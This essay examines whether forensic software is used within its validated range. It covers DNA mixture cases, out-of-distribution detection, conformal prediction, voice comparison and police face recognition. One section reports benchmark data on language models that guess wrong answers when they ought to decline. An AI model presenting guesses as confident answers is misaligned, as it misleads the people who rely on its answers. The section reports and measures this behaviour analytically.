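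Orrick considered whether Hopper had a reliable basis for counting four contributors, without deciding which count was right. Several facts cast doubt on that basis. The sample contained 0.65 nanograms of DNA, less than the 1 nanogram the institute preferred. The DNA had degraded, and the 2018 chart showed fewer alleles than the 2012 chart at the same loci. One of the two loci with seven alleles also had a faint peak below the detection threshold. If that peak was an eighth allele, the mixture could have come from four people only if each had two different alleles there, they shared none, and no alleles had dropped out.

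The most troubling part of the case is that the sample lost alleles as it aged, which made it harder to analyse but also made it look simpler. One analyst had placed the mixture outside the limit, but six years later it appeared to be within it.

The institute had not recognized any of the five-person test mixtures as having five contributors. Hopper explained that the contributors happened to share alleles, so no locus could show more than eight. Orrick thought this explanation weakened the institute's case further, because strangers whose DNA is on a door handle can also happen to share alleles, and he excluded the evidence.

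Hopper had also rerun the calculation with five contributors, and the ratio fell to about 60,000. Prosecutors argued that this made little difference. But the institute had never validated Bullet on five-person mixtures, and Hopper said he would not rely on the figure. Orrick refused to use it for any purpose, because a result from outside the validated range cannot show that it is safe to use Bullet there. He suggested that the jury might have heard both ratios if the institute had been able to recognise five-person mixtures and had tested Bullet on them.

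### Whether undercounting favours the defendant

The government's fallback argument in *Ortiz* was that even if the gun carried six people's DNA, analyzing the sample as a five-person mixture would tend to clear actual contributors and would seldom implicate anyone else.

When the analyst enters too few contributors, the software has to pair alleles that do not belong together. Bright and colleagues describe a five-person mixture that an analyst took for a four-person one. One locus showed eight tall peaks, so each of the four supposed contributors had to have two different alleles there. One real contributor had inherited allele 18 from both parents, so that person no longer fitted, and the software gave them a likelihood ratio of zero. Entering too many contributors adds an imaginary person with almost no DNA, who could have nearly any genotype, so more non-contributors get ratios slightly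 above 1.

The government relied on three studies. The FBI had deliberately undercounted the contributors to three mixtures, each of three people, and saw no effect. Bright and colleagues concluded that a wrong count leaves the likelihood ratio for a true contributor either correct or too low. In San Diego's own validation, undercounting the contributors to five-person mixtures implicated some non-contributors, but with ratios no higher than 539. A ratio of 542 million therefore looked far too large to be an artefact of miscounting.

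Curiel rejected the argument. He wrote that none of the studies had analysed how a wrong count affects six-person mixtures, and that mixtures of three or four people do not reliably predict how larger ones behave. San Diego's false inclusions also contradicted the trend in the other studies. If the count did not matter, the laboratory could have avoided the crashes by running all its six-person samples as five, but its manual forbade that. The government also could not rely on the size of the ratio, because a judge has to assess the method, not its conclusion.

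On the first point there was more evidence than the ruling suggests. Analysts had undercounted the contributors to all 65 six-person mixtures in the 31-laboratory study, so Bright and colleagues in effect ran every one through STRmix with too low a number. They compared each mixture with 10,000 simulated strangers, making 650,000 comparisons. Even with a correct count, up to 65 of these (1 in 10,000) could acceptably give a ratio of 10,000 or more. Only one did, at 11,188. The highest ratio for a stranger in the whole study was about 506,000, less than a thousandth of the figure for Ortiz.

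This supports the government, but not enough to decide a case by itself. The mixtures came from one laboratory and a handful of donors, the simulated strangers were unrelated to the contributors, and 650,000 comparisons are too few to show how often a ratio in the hundreds of millions is wrong. Undercounting could also harm strangers, since six of the study's twenty false ratios above 10,000 came from undercounted mixtures, one of them as high as 134,000. Gill and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop STRmix, were more careful than the government. They wrote that undercounting "usually, but not always" works against a true contributor with little DNA in the mixture.

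Ortiz's DNA may well have been on the gun. But the prosecutors had to justify using the software on this sample, and their best data came from another laboratory.

### How far the range extends

The courts in these cases started from PCAST's 2016 report, which examined the published evidence on DNA mixtures. The panel considered probabilistic genotyping promising, but found it established only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. It expected this range to grow as researchers published more. A later addendum applied the 20 per cent condition to the person of interest instead of the smallest contributor. A sample can therefore meet the later condition but fail the original one, for example if a suspect left most of the DNA and someone else left only traces.

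Bright and colleagues set out to extend the range of mixtures on which STRmix had been tested. In 2,293 of their 2,825 mixtures, at least one person had contributed less than 20 per cent of the DNA. They concluded that STRmix was valid well beyond PCAST's limits. PCAST had asked for studies by researchers with no stake in the outcome. The 31 laboratories in this study chose the mixtures, but staff at the New Zealand institute that helped create STRmix ran the analyses.

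Judges have mostly accepted the software's use on a wider range of mixtures. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota considered swabs from a gun. The laboratory found DNA from four people, one of whom had contributed only 6 per cent. It attributed an estimated 56 per cent to Kenneth Lewis, with a likelihood ratio of over a billion. The mixture had more contributors than either version of PCAST's test allowed, but the court found that the newer studies covered it and admitted the evidence against Lewis.

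The same laboratory had also ruled out the police officers and the landlord as contributors, but that evidence was not admitted because it fell below the threshold at which STRmix had proved reliable. A single run of the software on one sample had produced one result within the reliable range and another outside it, so a flag on the whole sample would have been wrong for one of them.

Prosecutors in *Ortiz* pointed out that the laboratory in *Lewis* had miscounted contributors in 55 to 65 per cent of cases in its tests, and the judge had still admitted the evidence. Curiel replied that little about the sample in *Lewis* suggested an undercount, as the swabs had held plenty of good DNA. That distinction is fair, but it means the evidence is most likely to be admitted when an undercount is hardest to see, because a sixth contributor whose alleles all overlap with other people's leaves no extra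 peaks for a defence expert to find.

The strongest authority for the opposing view is a federal appeal, *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Judge Sutton and two other judges reviewed a case in which police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The trial judge had appointed two experts. Both thought STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable for this sample, and the judge excluded the result. The appeal court reversed, holding that disputes over how accurate an accepted technique is in a given case are usually for cross-examination.

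That approach would leave most arguments over the number of contributors to jurors. It predates the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which favors leaving fewer of them to jurors. Curiel quoted *Gissantaner* but still excluded the evidence, as Orrick had done earlier, because every later calculation depends on the number of contributors. This makes an error in that number hard to treat as a detail for the jury.

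In New Jersey, the argument has turned to whether the developers of STRmix did too much of the testing themselves. After a hearing of several weeks, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office urged a state judge to admit STRmix results in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). The office reported that 89 American laboratory systems were using the program in casework by November 2024. John Buckleton, one of the developers, testified that they had run over 9 billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to the samples, and had published over 100 million of them. Prosecutors argued that few others would take on the testing, as validating the program at the state police laboratory alone had taken thousands of hours.

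Buckleton held that reliability depends on all this data combined, and that nobody needs to focus narrowly on one laboratory. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office cited a 2024 study by researchers outside the development team, who analysed mixtures with settings from different laboratories. The likelihood ratios changed, but fewer than 0.05 per cent of those above 50 would have led to a different or misleading conclusion.

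This is persuasive about the software's arithmetic, but not about the count of contributors, which people make with their own equipment and habits. The Serological Research Institute's own small test showed that it could not recognise a fifth person, which Orrick could not have learned from a billion comparisons done elsewhere.

Cybergenetics, which makes the rival program TrueAllele, would rather raise the limit. In *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* (2024), the company cites a 2019 validation study on mixtures of up to ten people and argues that "artificial limits" leave useful evidence unreported. The company has an obvious interest, and its founder, Mark Perlin, co-wrote the study. But its argument has some force, because San Diego set its old limit of four because of its computers, and a laboratory that can handle ten people will have far fewer samples above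 its limit. However, testing one program on ten-person mixtures does not extend the range of another, and a mixture of ten people usually provides less information about each of them.

### How much the limit filters out

Laboratories can avoid relying on a single estimate of the number of contributors. In its *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025), SWGDAM, a working group of scientists at American and Canadian forensic laboratories, accepts that the true number is unknown and advises analysts to make their first estimate without considering the suspect's genotype. If three and four people are both plausible, the analyst may calculate a likelihood ratio for each or let the software consider both. Laboratories should also have procedures for identifying and recording data that the software cannot handle, such as mixtures with too many contributors.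 The guidelines are not binding, and each laboratory has to work out how to recognise such mixtures.

Gill and colleagues explain how to combine the ratios when the number is uncertain. Each gets a weight equal to the probability of that number, judged from the chart on the assumption that the suspect did not contribute. With the figures from *Williams*, and weights invented for illustration of 30 per cent for four people and 70 per cent for five, the result would be:

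LR = 0.3 × 270,000 + 0.7 × 60,000 = 123,000

This is more honest than choosing one number and ignoring the other, but it works only if the laboratory has validated the software for both. The institute had not validated Bullet for five contributors, and San Diego could not have used this method for five and six either. The method helps when all the possible numbers of contributors are within the validated range, but not when the doubt is about whether the mixture exceeds that range, which is when the limit matters.

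Counting the contributors to a mixture more accurately would help. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has trained a machine-learning tool that estimates their number more accurately than the highest allele count does, at least on the institute's own data. To match that accuracy, another laboratory would need a large set of its own mixtures with known contributors, and it would then have to find out how often the tool was wrong.

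A simple calculation shows why that matters. Imagine that a laboratory with a limit of five receives 1,000 samples, of which 100 have six contributors. If 86 per cent of those look like five or fewer, as in the Coble simulation, the analysts stop 14 and let 86 through. Assume that they correctly pass all 900 of the others. The software then runs on 986 samples, 86 of them out of range:

86 / 986 ≈ 8.7 per cent

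Without any limit, the out-of-range share would have been 10 per cent. It would also be 10 per cent if the analysts missed every six-person mixture, as analysts did with the 65 in the 31-laboratory study. To bring it down to 1 per cent, they would have to catch 91 of the 100. If they caught the same 14 but wrongly rejected 90 of the 900 good samples, the share would be 9.6 per cent, and the laboratory would have lost 90 usable results for almost no gain.

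The check on the input has its own error rate, separate from the software's. A laboratory can measure that rate only by giving its analysts mixtures with more contributors than the limit allows. San Diego's validation study included no six-person mixtures, so the laboratory could not say how often its analysts would mistake a six-person mixture for a five-person one.

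## How software can detect an input it was not tested for

A trained analyst has to count the people in a DNA mixture, but software can check many other inputs by itself. Computer scientists use the term *out-of-distribution detection* for recognising an input unlike the data a program learned from. An out-of-range input is slightly different, because it is of a kind on which nobody has measured the program's error rate. For example, a face-recognition program may have learned from millions of blurred photographs without anyone measuring how often it is wrong about them. A blurred photograph then resembles the training data but falls outside the program's validated range, so comparing it only with the training data may be the wrong check for a court.

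### Fixed limits on measurable properties

The simplest check is the kind a breath tester uses. The developer picks properties that software can measure, sets limits for each, and makes the tool refuse any input that breaks one:

accept x only if aⱼ ≤ mⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ for every property j

Here mⱼ(x) is the value of property j for input x, such as the number of pixels between the eyes in a photograph or the amount of DNA in a sample, and aⱼ and bⱼ are its limits. The limits should come from testing. Suppose a face-matching tool wrongly matches strangers 0.1 per cent of the time with 100 pixels between the eyes, 0.3 per cent with 60 and 4 per cent with 30. A police force that would accept up to 0.5 per cent could set the lower limit at 60.

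A defence lawyer can check whether the photograph meets a limit like that. But a limit on pixels doesn't exclude a face turned away from the camera. Combinations are also hard to cover, because a tool may work with few pixels or with poor light but not with both at once. Five properties at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and testing each on just 100 pairs of photographs would take 24,300 pairs.

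### Distance from known data

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called *features*, on the way to its answer. Similar inputs usually get similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new input's features lie from those of inputs it already has. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The new input's features are z, the average features of the known data are μ, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If there are only two features and they vary independently, the formula becomes:

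D² = (d₁ / s₁)² + (d₂ / s₂)²

where d is the distance from the average on each feature and s is that feature's usual spread. Take spreads of 10 and 2. An input 10 units from the average on the first feature and 6 on the second has D² = 1 + 9 = 10. If the known data follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them have a D² below about 6, so the detector flags this input. Another input might be 20 units out on the first feature and exactly average on the second. It is further away in plain distance, but its D² is only 4 and it passes, because the first feature often varies that much.

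Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest few known examples. With either method, the developer does not have to list every property that could go wrong, which is the main advantage over fixed limits. But a lawyer can do little with the fact that a photograph scored 10 when the limit was 6. And if the network's features ignore whatever makes the input unusual, the distance will be small and the detector will not flag the input.

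### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, the tool estimates the risk that its answer is wrong and gives no answer when the risk is too high. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on language models that choose between options, sets out the two quantities to watch. With r(x) as the risk score and τ as the threshold:

coverage = P(r(x) ≤ τ)

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | r(x) ≤ τ)

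Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold usually reduces both. With invented figures for 1,000 inputs, the trade might look like this:

| Rule | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Answer if at least 80% confident | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Answer if at least 95% confident | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

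A developer can make such a table from a validation study and let the institution choose a row. But the figures hold only for inputs like those in the study. Selective prediction sets aside hard inputs of a familiar kind well, but it helps with unfamiliar ones only if they also lower the tool's confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right answer. A program that identifies the model of shoe that left a print, for example, would list the models that could have left it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual version.

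1. The laboratory sets aside 500 prints of known origin that the program has not learned from. These are the calibration data.
2. For each print, it takes the probability the program gave to the correct model and subtracts it from 1. The higher this score, the worse the program did.
3. It sorts the scores and finds the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of prints, α is the share of misses it will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.1, that is the 451st of the 500. Say the score there is 0.85.
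4. For a new print, the program lists every model to which it gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(correct answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 500 calibration prints, the chance is between 90 and 90.2 per cent, though the upper figure needs a small adjustment for tied scores. This holds even for a bad program, but its lists will be long and useless.

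The proof depends on *exchangeability*. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that data are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. If the data are exchangeable, the new print's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 501 scores. The probability that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or 90 per cent, and in those cases the correct model is on the list.

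If a laboratory makes its own prints on clean tiles and then receives one that police lifted from a muddy doorstep, it has no reason to think the ranks are equally likely. The muddy print will probably score worse than most of the clean ones. The guarantee no longer applies, but the program still produces a list that looks much like any other.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If 900 of 1,000 prints are sharp, their lists might contain the right model 94 per cent of the time. The lists for the 100 smudged prints could then contain it only 54 per cent of the time, and the overall rate would still be 90 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that the simple method tends to fall below the guaranteed rate on hard groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can extend the guarantee to each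 individual case, such as a defendant's single print, without assumptions about the data.

A laboratory might also report a result only when the list has a single entry, but the 90 per cent figure does not carry over to the reported results. If 600 of 1,000 lists have one entry, all 100 of the permitted misses could be among those 600, an error rate of one in six.

The same ranking idea can turn a distance into a test for unfamiliar inputs:

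p = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as distant) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 500 calibration inputs are at least as distant as the new one, p is 10/501, or about 2 per cent. A tool that flags every input with p at or below 5 per cent will wrongly flag no more than about 5 per cent of exchangeable inputs. The calculation does not guarantee that the tool will catch any minimum share of out-of-range inputs.

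### What a detector does to the error rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 inputs, 100 are out of range. The tool is wrong about 2 per cent of the in-range inputs and 30 per cent of the out-of-range ones. A detector catches 80 of the 100 out-of-range inputs and wrongly flags 45 in-range inputs. The tool gives no result for flagged inputs.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
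| In-range inputs accepted | 900 | 855 |
| Out-of-range inputs accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Expected errors | 18 + 30 = 48 | 17.1 + 6 = 23.1 |
| Results given | 1,000 | 875 |
| Error among accepted results | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Cases with no result | 0 | 125 |

The detector nearly halves the error rate, but it leaves 125 cases without a result, including 45 that the tool could have handled normally. It also misses 20 out-of-range inputs. The tool still gets 30 per cent of these wrong, and its results for them now look reliable because the detector did not flag the inputs.

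The calculation assumes that those 20 are typical of the 100, but they may be worse if whatever makes the detector fail also makes the tool fail. If the tool were wrong on 50 per cent of the 20, the total would be 3.1 per cent.

A flag is also less useful when out-of-range inputs are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs were out of range, the same detector would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 50, so six flags in seven would be false alarms. The error rate would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1 per cent. An examiner who saw mostly false alarms might well stop reading the flags.

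### How well detectors do in tests

Catching 80 out of 100 is realistic for some kinds of unfamiliar input and far too optimistic for others. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested detectors on image classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as animal species and household objects. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs, then counted how many photographs from outside the 1,000 classes it accepted. The detector in the example also accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs (it wrongly flags 45 of 900), so their miss rates can be applied to it directly.

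| Unfamiliar photographs | Missed by the best of 21 detectors | Error among accepted results in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| NINCO, a set cleaned of familiar objects | 16.9% | 2.5% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 2.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 4.0% |

All five rows use the same classifier, but one detector was best on plants and a different one on IN1k-OOD. A police laboratory has to choose a detector before it knows what inputs will come in, while the researchers could choose the best one after seeing the results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports that several existing detectors do well on some datasets and poorly on others, and its new method is not the best on every dataset.

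The last set in the table is hard because its 655 photographs all look much like something familiar. They came from the classifiers' own standard test collection, where people had mislabelled them. One photograph labelled an electric ray shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Three annotators checked the doubtful cases together and kept only photographs they could assign to a definite class outside the 1,000. Larger classifiers barely helped, and the best combination of eight classifiers and 21 detectors still missed 64.4 per cent.

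Rozumnyi and colleagues improved detection by using models that match images to written names and giving the detector a list of things outside the 1,000 classes. The detector counted an image as unfamiliar if it matched a name on that list better than the names of the classes. With general dictionary words on the list, eight such models missed 75 per cent of unfamiliar images on average. When a language model proposed close relatives of each class, the average fell to 59 per cent, and the best model missed 51 per cent. With the true names of the outside objects, which no real user would have, the average fell to 14 per cent, and one model missed only 6 per cent. The models could mostly tell the objects apart when given the right names. A laboratory can get some information about what those objects are by deliberately testing inputs just beyond its limits.

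These benchmarks test for unfamiliar objects. A blurred face is a familiar object in a poor image, so a detector that spots fish among photographs of furniture may be bad at spotting blur. The miss rates show how widely detection can vary, but a court cannot infer from them what a face-recognition or DNA program would miss.

### Why no detector works for every kind of input

One reason is overconfidence. A classifier usually turns its internal scores into probabilities with this formula:

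P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The score for class k is zₖ, and the sum runs over the classes the program knows. The probabilities therefore always add up to 1, with nothing left over for "none of these". If three classes score 4, 1.5 and 1, the top class gets 88 per cent. If an unfamiliar input has the same features at twice the strength, and the scores double to 8, 3 and 2, the top class gets 99 per cent, so the program's confidence rises even though the input is further from anything it learned from.

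*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studied the effect partly by testing a cancer-detection program on images from a different hospital system. As the test data differed more from the training data, refusing the least confident answers removed fewer of the mistakes than it should have, and the tools became "over-confidently wrong". A standard correction called temperature scaling brought the stated confidence closer to the real error rate but did not fix this problem. A tool has to rank inputs correctly to refuse the right ones, and making every answer less confident mostly leaves the ranking unchanged.

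*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is fundamental, because detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some detectors treat an uncertain input as an unfamiliar one, but an ordinary photograph of identical twins should leave a face recognition program uncertain. Detectors that rely on distance make a similar mistake, since an input can be far from the average and harmless, or close to it and new. The paper finds that bigger models, more data and combinations of both kinds of detector do not remove these errors. That is a strong claim, and the low miss rate on plants shows that detectors can still work very well when the unfamiliar inputs are obviously different.

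Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. In simplified terms, any useful detector has to accept some inputs, and if nothing is known about what the out-of-range inputs will be like, they could all resemble the accepted ones and go undetected. Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of their theorems may not hold in practice.

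*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Fang's approach requires one fixed amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given type. If the amount may depend on the particular problem, detection becomes possible in several of the cases Fang's approach rules out. This is of limited help to a laboratory, which may not know which problem it has and so cannot tell when it has collected enough data.

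*Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that a guarantee can hold when the data change only if it rests on an assumption about the change or the tool is allowed to abstain. Some methods reject a whole batch of inputs if it looks too different from the training data. This could suit a laboratory that has just changed its equipment, but it is little use for a single photograph.

Software that abstains often enough to keep its error rate below a guaranteed limit can leave very few inputs with an answer. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) examined rules designed to keep the error rate among accepted signals below a chosen limit. When the researchers deliberately shifted the data, one of these rules exceeded the limit in 11 to 30 per cent of runs. They then calculated a threshold for each group of data and applied the strictest, which reduced the failures to between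 0 and 7 per cent. On forensic data, this eliminated all the observed failures but cut the share of inputs that could get an answer from 70 to 3 per cent. The error limit in that test was 40 per cent, which no court should accept. Small samples explain part of the drop in answers, so a laboratory with more calibration data for each group would probably keep more of its results.

Another remedy is to keep recalibrating the software. *SHIFT-JEV* describes a system that may receive a batch of inputs with correct answers each time conditions change, and uses them to keep its error rate under the limit. A company can often find out later whether its software was right, but a crime laboratory usually cannot, because a conviction is poor proof of who was in the photograph, particularly if the software's answer helped secure the conviction.

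### Language models that guess

A general-purpose language model has no validated range for most of the jobs people give it. Whether it declines a question it cannot answer therefore depends largely on how its developer trained it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. The current version has 3,000 of them, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's page on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as the test is called, defines the "hallucination rate" as:

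wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Report | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
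| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 per cent of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 11 per cent of the rest, or about 5 in every 100 questions overall. Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to 50 per cent of the questions it did not get right. Its overall score, which is roughly the number right minus the number wrong per 100 questions, was 48, which implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, Claude answered 83 per cent of the questions and was wrong on 21 per cent of those, while Gemini answered 63 per cent and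 was wrong on 7 per cent. Claude got more questions right, but someone with a single answer and no way to check it would be better off with Gemini's.

More capable models are not necessarily better at declining to answer. Carbon got 10 percentage points more of the questions right than Argon, but guessed more often when it should have declined. The rate of such guesses also rose between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An institution that has tested how often one version declines would have to repeat the test after an upgrade. It would also have to test the kind of question it asks in its own work, because a model that declines to give an uncertain date may still guess who wrote a student's essay.

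### Testing under the conditions of the case

Forensic scientists who compare voices test a system on recordings like those in the case before they use it on the case itself, so the software does not need to recognise an unfamiliar input. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure. Its thirteen contributors, two of them anonymous, included researchers, practitioners and people with legal expertise.

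Suppose police have a threatening call, made from a mobile phone in traffic, and a recording of the suspect in a quiet interview room.

1. The analyst states the two propositions: that the suspect made the call, or that someone else from a defined population did, such as adult men with the same accent.
2. The analyst describes the conditions of both recordings, including noise, length, microphone and speaking style.
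3. The analyst finds or makes pairs of recordings in which one resembles the call and the other the interview. Some pairs have the same speaker and some have different speakers, and none of the speakers helped to train the system.
4. The system calculates a likelihood ratio for each pair without information about which pairs match.
5. If the results are good enough, the analyst runs the system on the call and the interview.

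An analyst can use an existing validation study if its conditions are similar enough to those of the case, or can reason from several studies whose conditions fall on either side of the case's and explain that reasoning. Otherwise the analyst needs new test data. If none is available, the consensus is that the analyst should not run the comparison. The analyst should also stop if the test shows that the likelihood ratios are systematically too high or too low.

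To measure performance, Morrison and colleagues use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a penalty averaged over all the test pairs:

Cllr = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

A likelihood ratio of 100 for two recordings of the same person adds a penalty of only 0.014 to the average for same-person pairs. The same ratio for recordings of two different people adds 6.66 to the average for different-person pairs, because it strongly supports the false proposition. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, which favours neither proposition, has a Cllr of exactly 1. A system with a Cllr below 1 provides some useful information, and according to the consensus, 1 is the only logical cut-off.

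Bad conditions therefore need not lead to a refusal. If traffic noise makes voices harder to tell apart, a system calibrated on noisy recordings gives ratios closer to 1, and the court hears weaker evidence. That seems better than the all-or-nothing choice in the earlier example, where 125 cases got no result. But it requires enough data from the right conditions, and calibrating on quiet recordings would leave the ratios misleadingly large.

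Software can also check the result after the comparison. If the ratios in the test ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case gives 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would regard the result as suspicious. The likely explanation is a mistake. Perhaps the test recordings did not match the real conditions. This check would miss an error that produced a ratio of 80.

The procedure still depends on someone deciding that the test recordings are similar enough, and Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. They want the analyst to tell the court this and describe the data, so that another expert can disagree. They also suggest measuring the mismatch, for example by comparing the signal-to-noise ratio, the amount of speech, the bandwidth or the traces of compression. Software could apply fixed limits to these measurements, but the consensus does not specify any. Other conditions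 are harder to measure. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) lists health, emotional state and possible disguise among the things an examiner should consider before interpreting any comparison, and an anonymous caller's health is usually unknown.

Some practitioners who work mainly by listening and measuring individual sounds object to the idea that only one kind of validation is acceptable. Kirchhübel and colleagues defend testing the competence of the human expert instead in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, a reply to a later article by Morrison. They argue that Morrison's position contradicts even the consensus he helped to write. They are right about its scope, since the consensus applies only to systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios. But testing experts only in good conditions would leave the same gap as testing software that way, so the experts would still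 need to be tested on noisy calls.

The consensus also covers only evidence meant for court, and expressly leaves out validation for investigations.

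## Face recognition: what police are told about a match

Police mostly use face recognition early in an investigation, the stage that the consensus on voice comparison doesn't cover. Under many departments' rules, a match is an investigative lead, not proof of identity. That is sensible, because the software looks for similar faces and an innocent person may have one. But this warning is usually in a policy or training manual, while the detective gets only a name and perhaps a score.

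### How a search works

1. An officer obtains a picture of the unknown person, called the *probe image*, often a still from a security camera.
2. The software finds the face, may resize or sharpen it, and converts it into a set of numbers called a *template*.
3. It compares the template with those of the photographs in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It returns a *candidate list* of the photographs that scored highest.
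5. Someone looks through the list and decides whether to pass a name to the investigator.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the face recognition program that British police use. It describes two settings that most such searches have: the maximum length of the candidate list and the *threshold*, the score a photograph must reach to appear on that list. With a very low threshold, the program offers candidates for almost any face, including that of someone not in the database. With a high threshold, it may return nothing, which is a form of abstention. But the threshold applies only to the score, and a blurred picture can score highly against a stranger.

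### What a 93 per cent match means

Some programs show the similarity score as a percentage, which makes it even easier to mistake for the probability that two photographs show the same person. That probability depends partly on the size of the database, because a larger one holds more strangers who score as high:

expected false candidates = photographs of other people × share of them that reach the score

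Suppose one stranger's photograph in a million scores at least 93 per cent against a particular probe image, and the culprit's own photograph does so 90 per cent of the time. The table applies these invented rates to three real databases, assuming that every photograph shows a different person and that the culprit is in each database. The St. Louis figure comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Florida figure (for 2022) from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and the British figure from Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

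| Database | Photographs | Expected false candidates | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis area mug shots | 250,000 | 0.25 | 78% |
| UK Police National Database | 19 million | 19 | 4.5% |
| FACES, Florida | 38.5 million | 38.5 | 2.3% |

The score is 93 per cent in every row. If the probe image were so poor that one stranger in 100,000 reached that score, the Florida search would produce 385 false candidates.

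A small database is less likely to include the culprit, and if the culprit is missing, every candidate is wrong. But the closest stranger in a database of 38.5 million faces will usually resemble the culprit more than the closest in a database of 250,000, so an officer or a witness will find that person harder to rule out.

### Checks on the probe image

Software could easily check an image of a face against some fixed limits. A federal standards body for forensic science, whose guidance the ACLU cites, advises that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. The angle of the head, the lighting, and anything covering the face also matter.

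Police systems mostly leave people to judge whether a result is reliable. The training materials for FACES, a database that the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs for at least 196 agencies, list the conditions that make results unreliable. According to the ACLU, they set no numerical limit on quality and leave the user to decide whether a candidate matches. In St. Louis the manual calls for a high-quality image, but the software did not enforce this. The Washington Post found that when a detective there uploaded a still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, the program returned several names.

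British users have also searched with unsuitable pictures. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 that users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising the Guardian's coverage). Staffordshire Police have searched with composite pictures, the modern form of a police sketch. One of the academics behind the composite system told Wilding (*The rise of facial recognition policing*, 2026) that recognition rates with such pictures are "very poor".

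Poor photographs in the database also cause problems, which a check on the probe image alone would miss. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

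In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that October. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a private law firm are now suing on his behalf, and most of what follows is their account. They make several of the allegations "upon information and belief", which means they believe them but cannot yet prove them.

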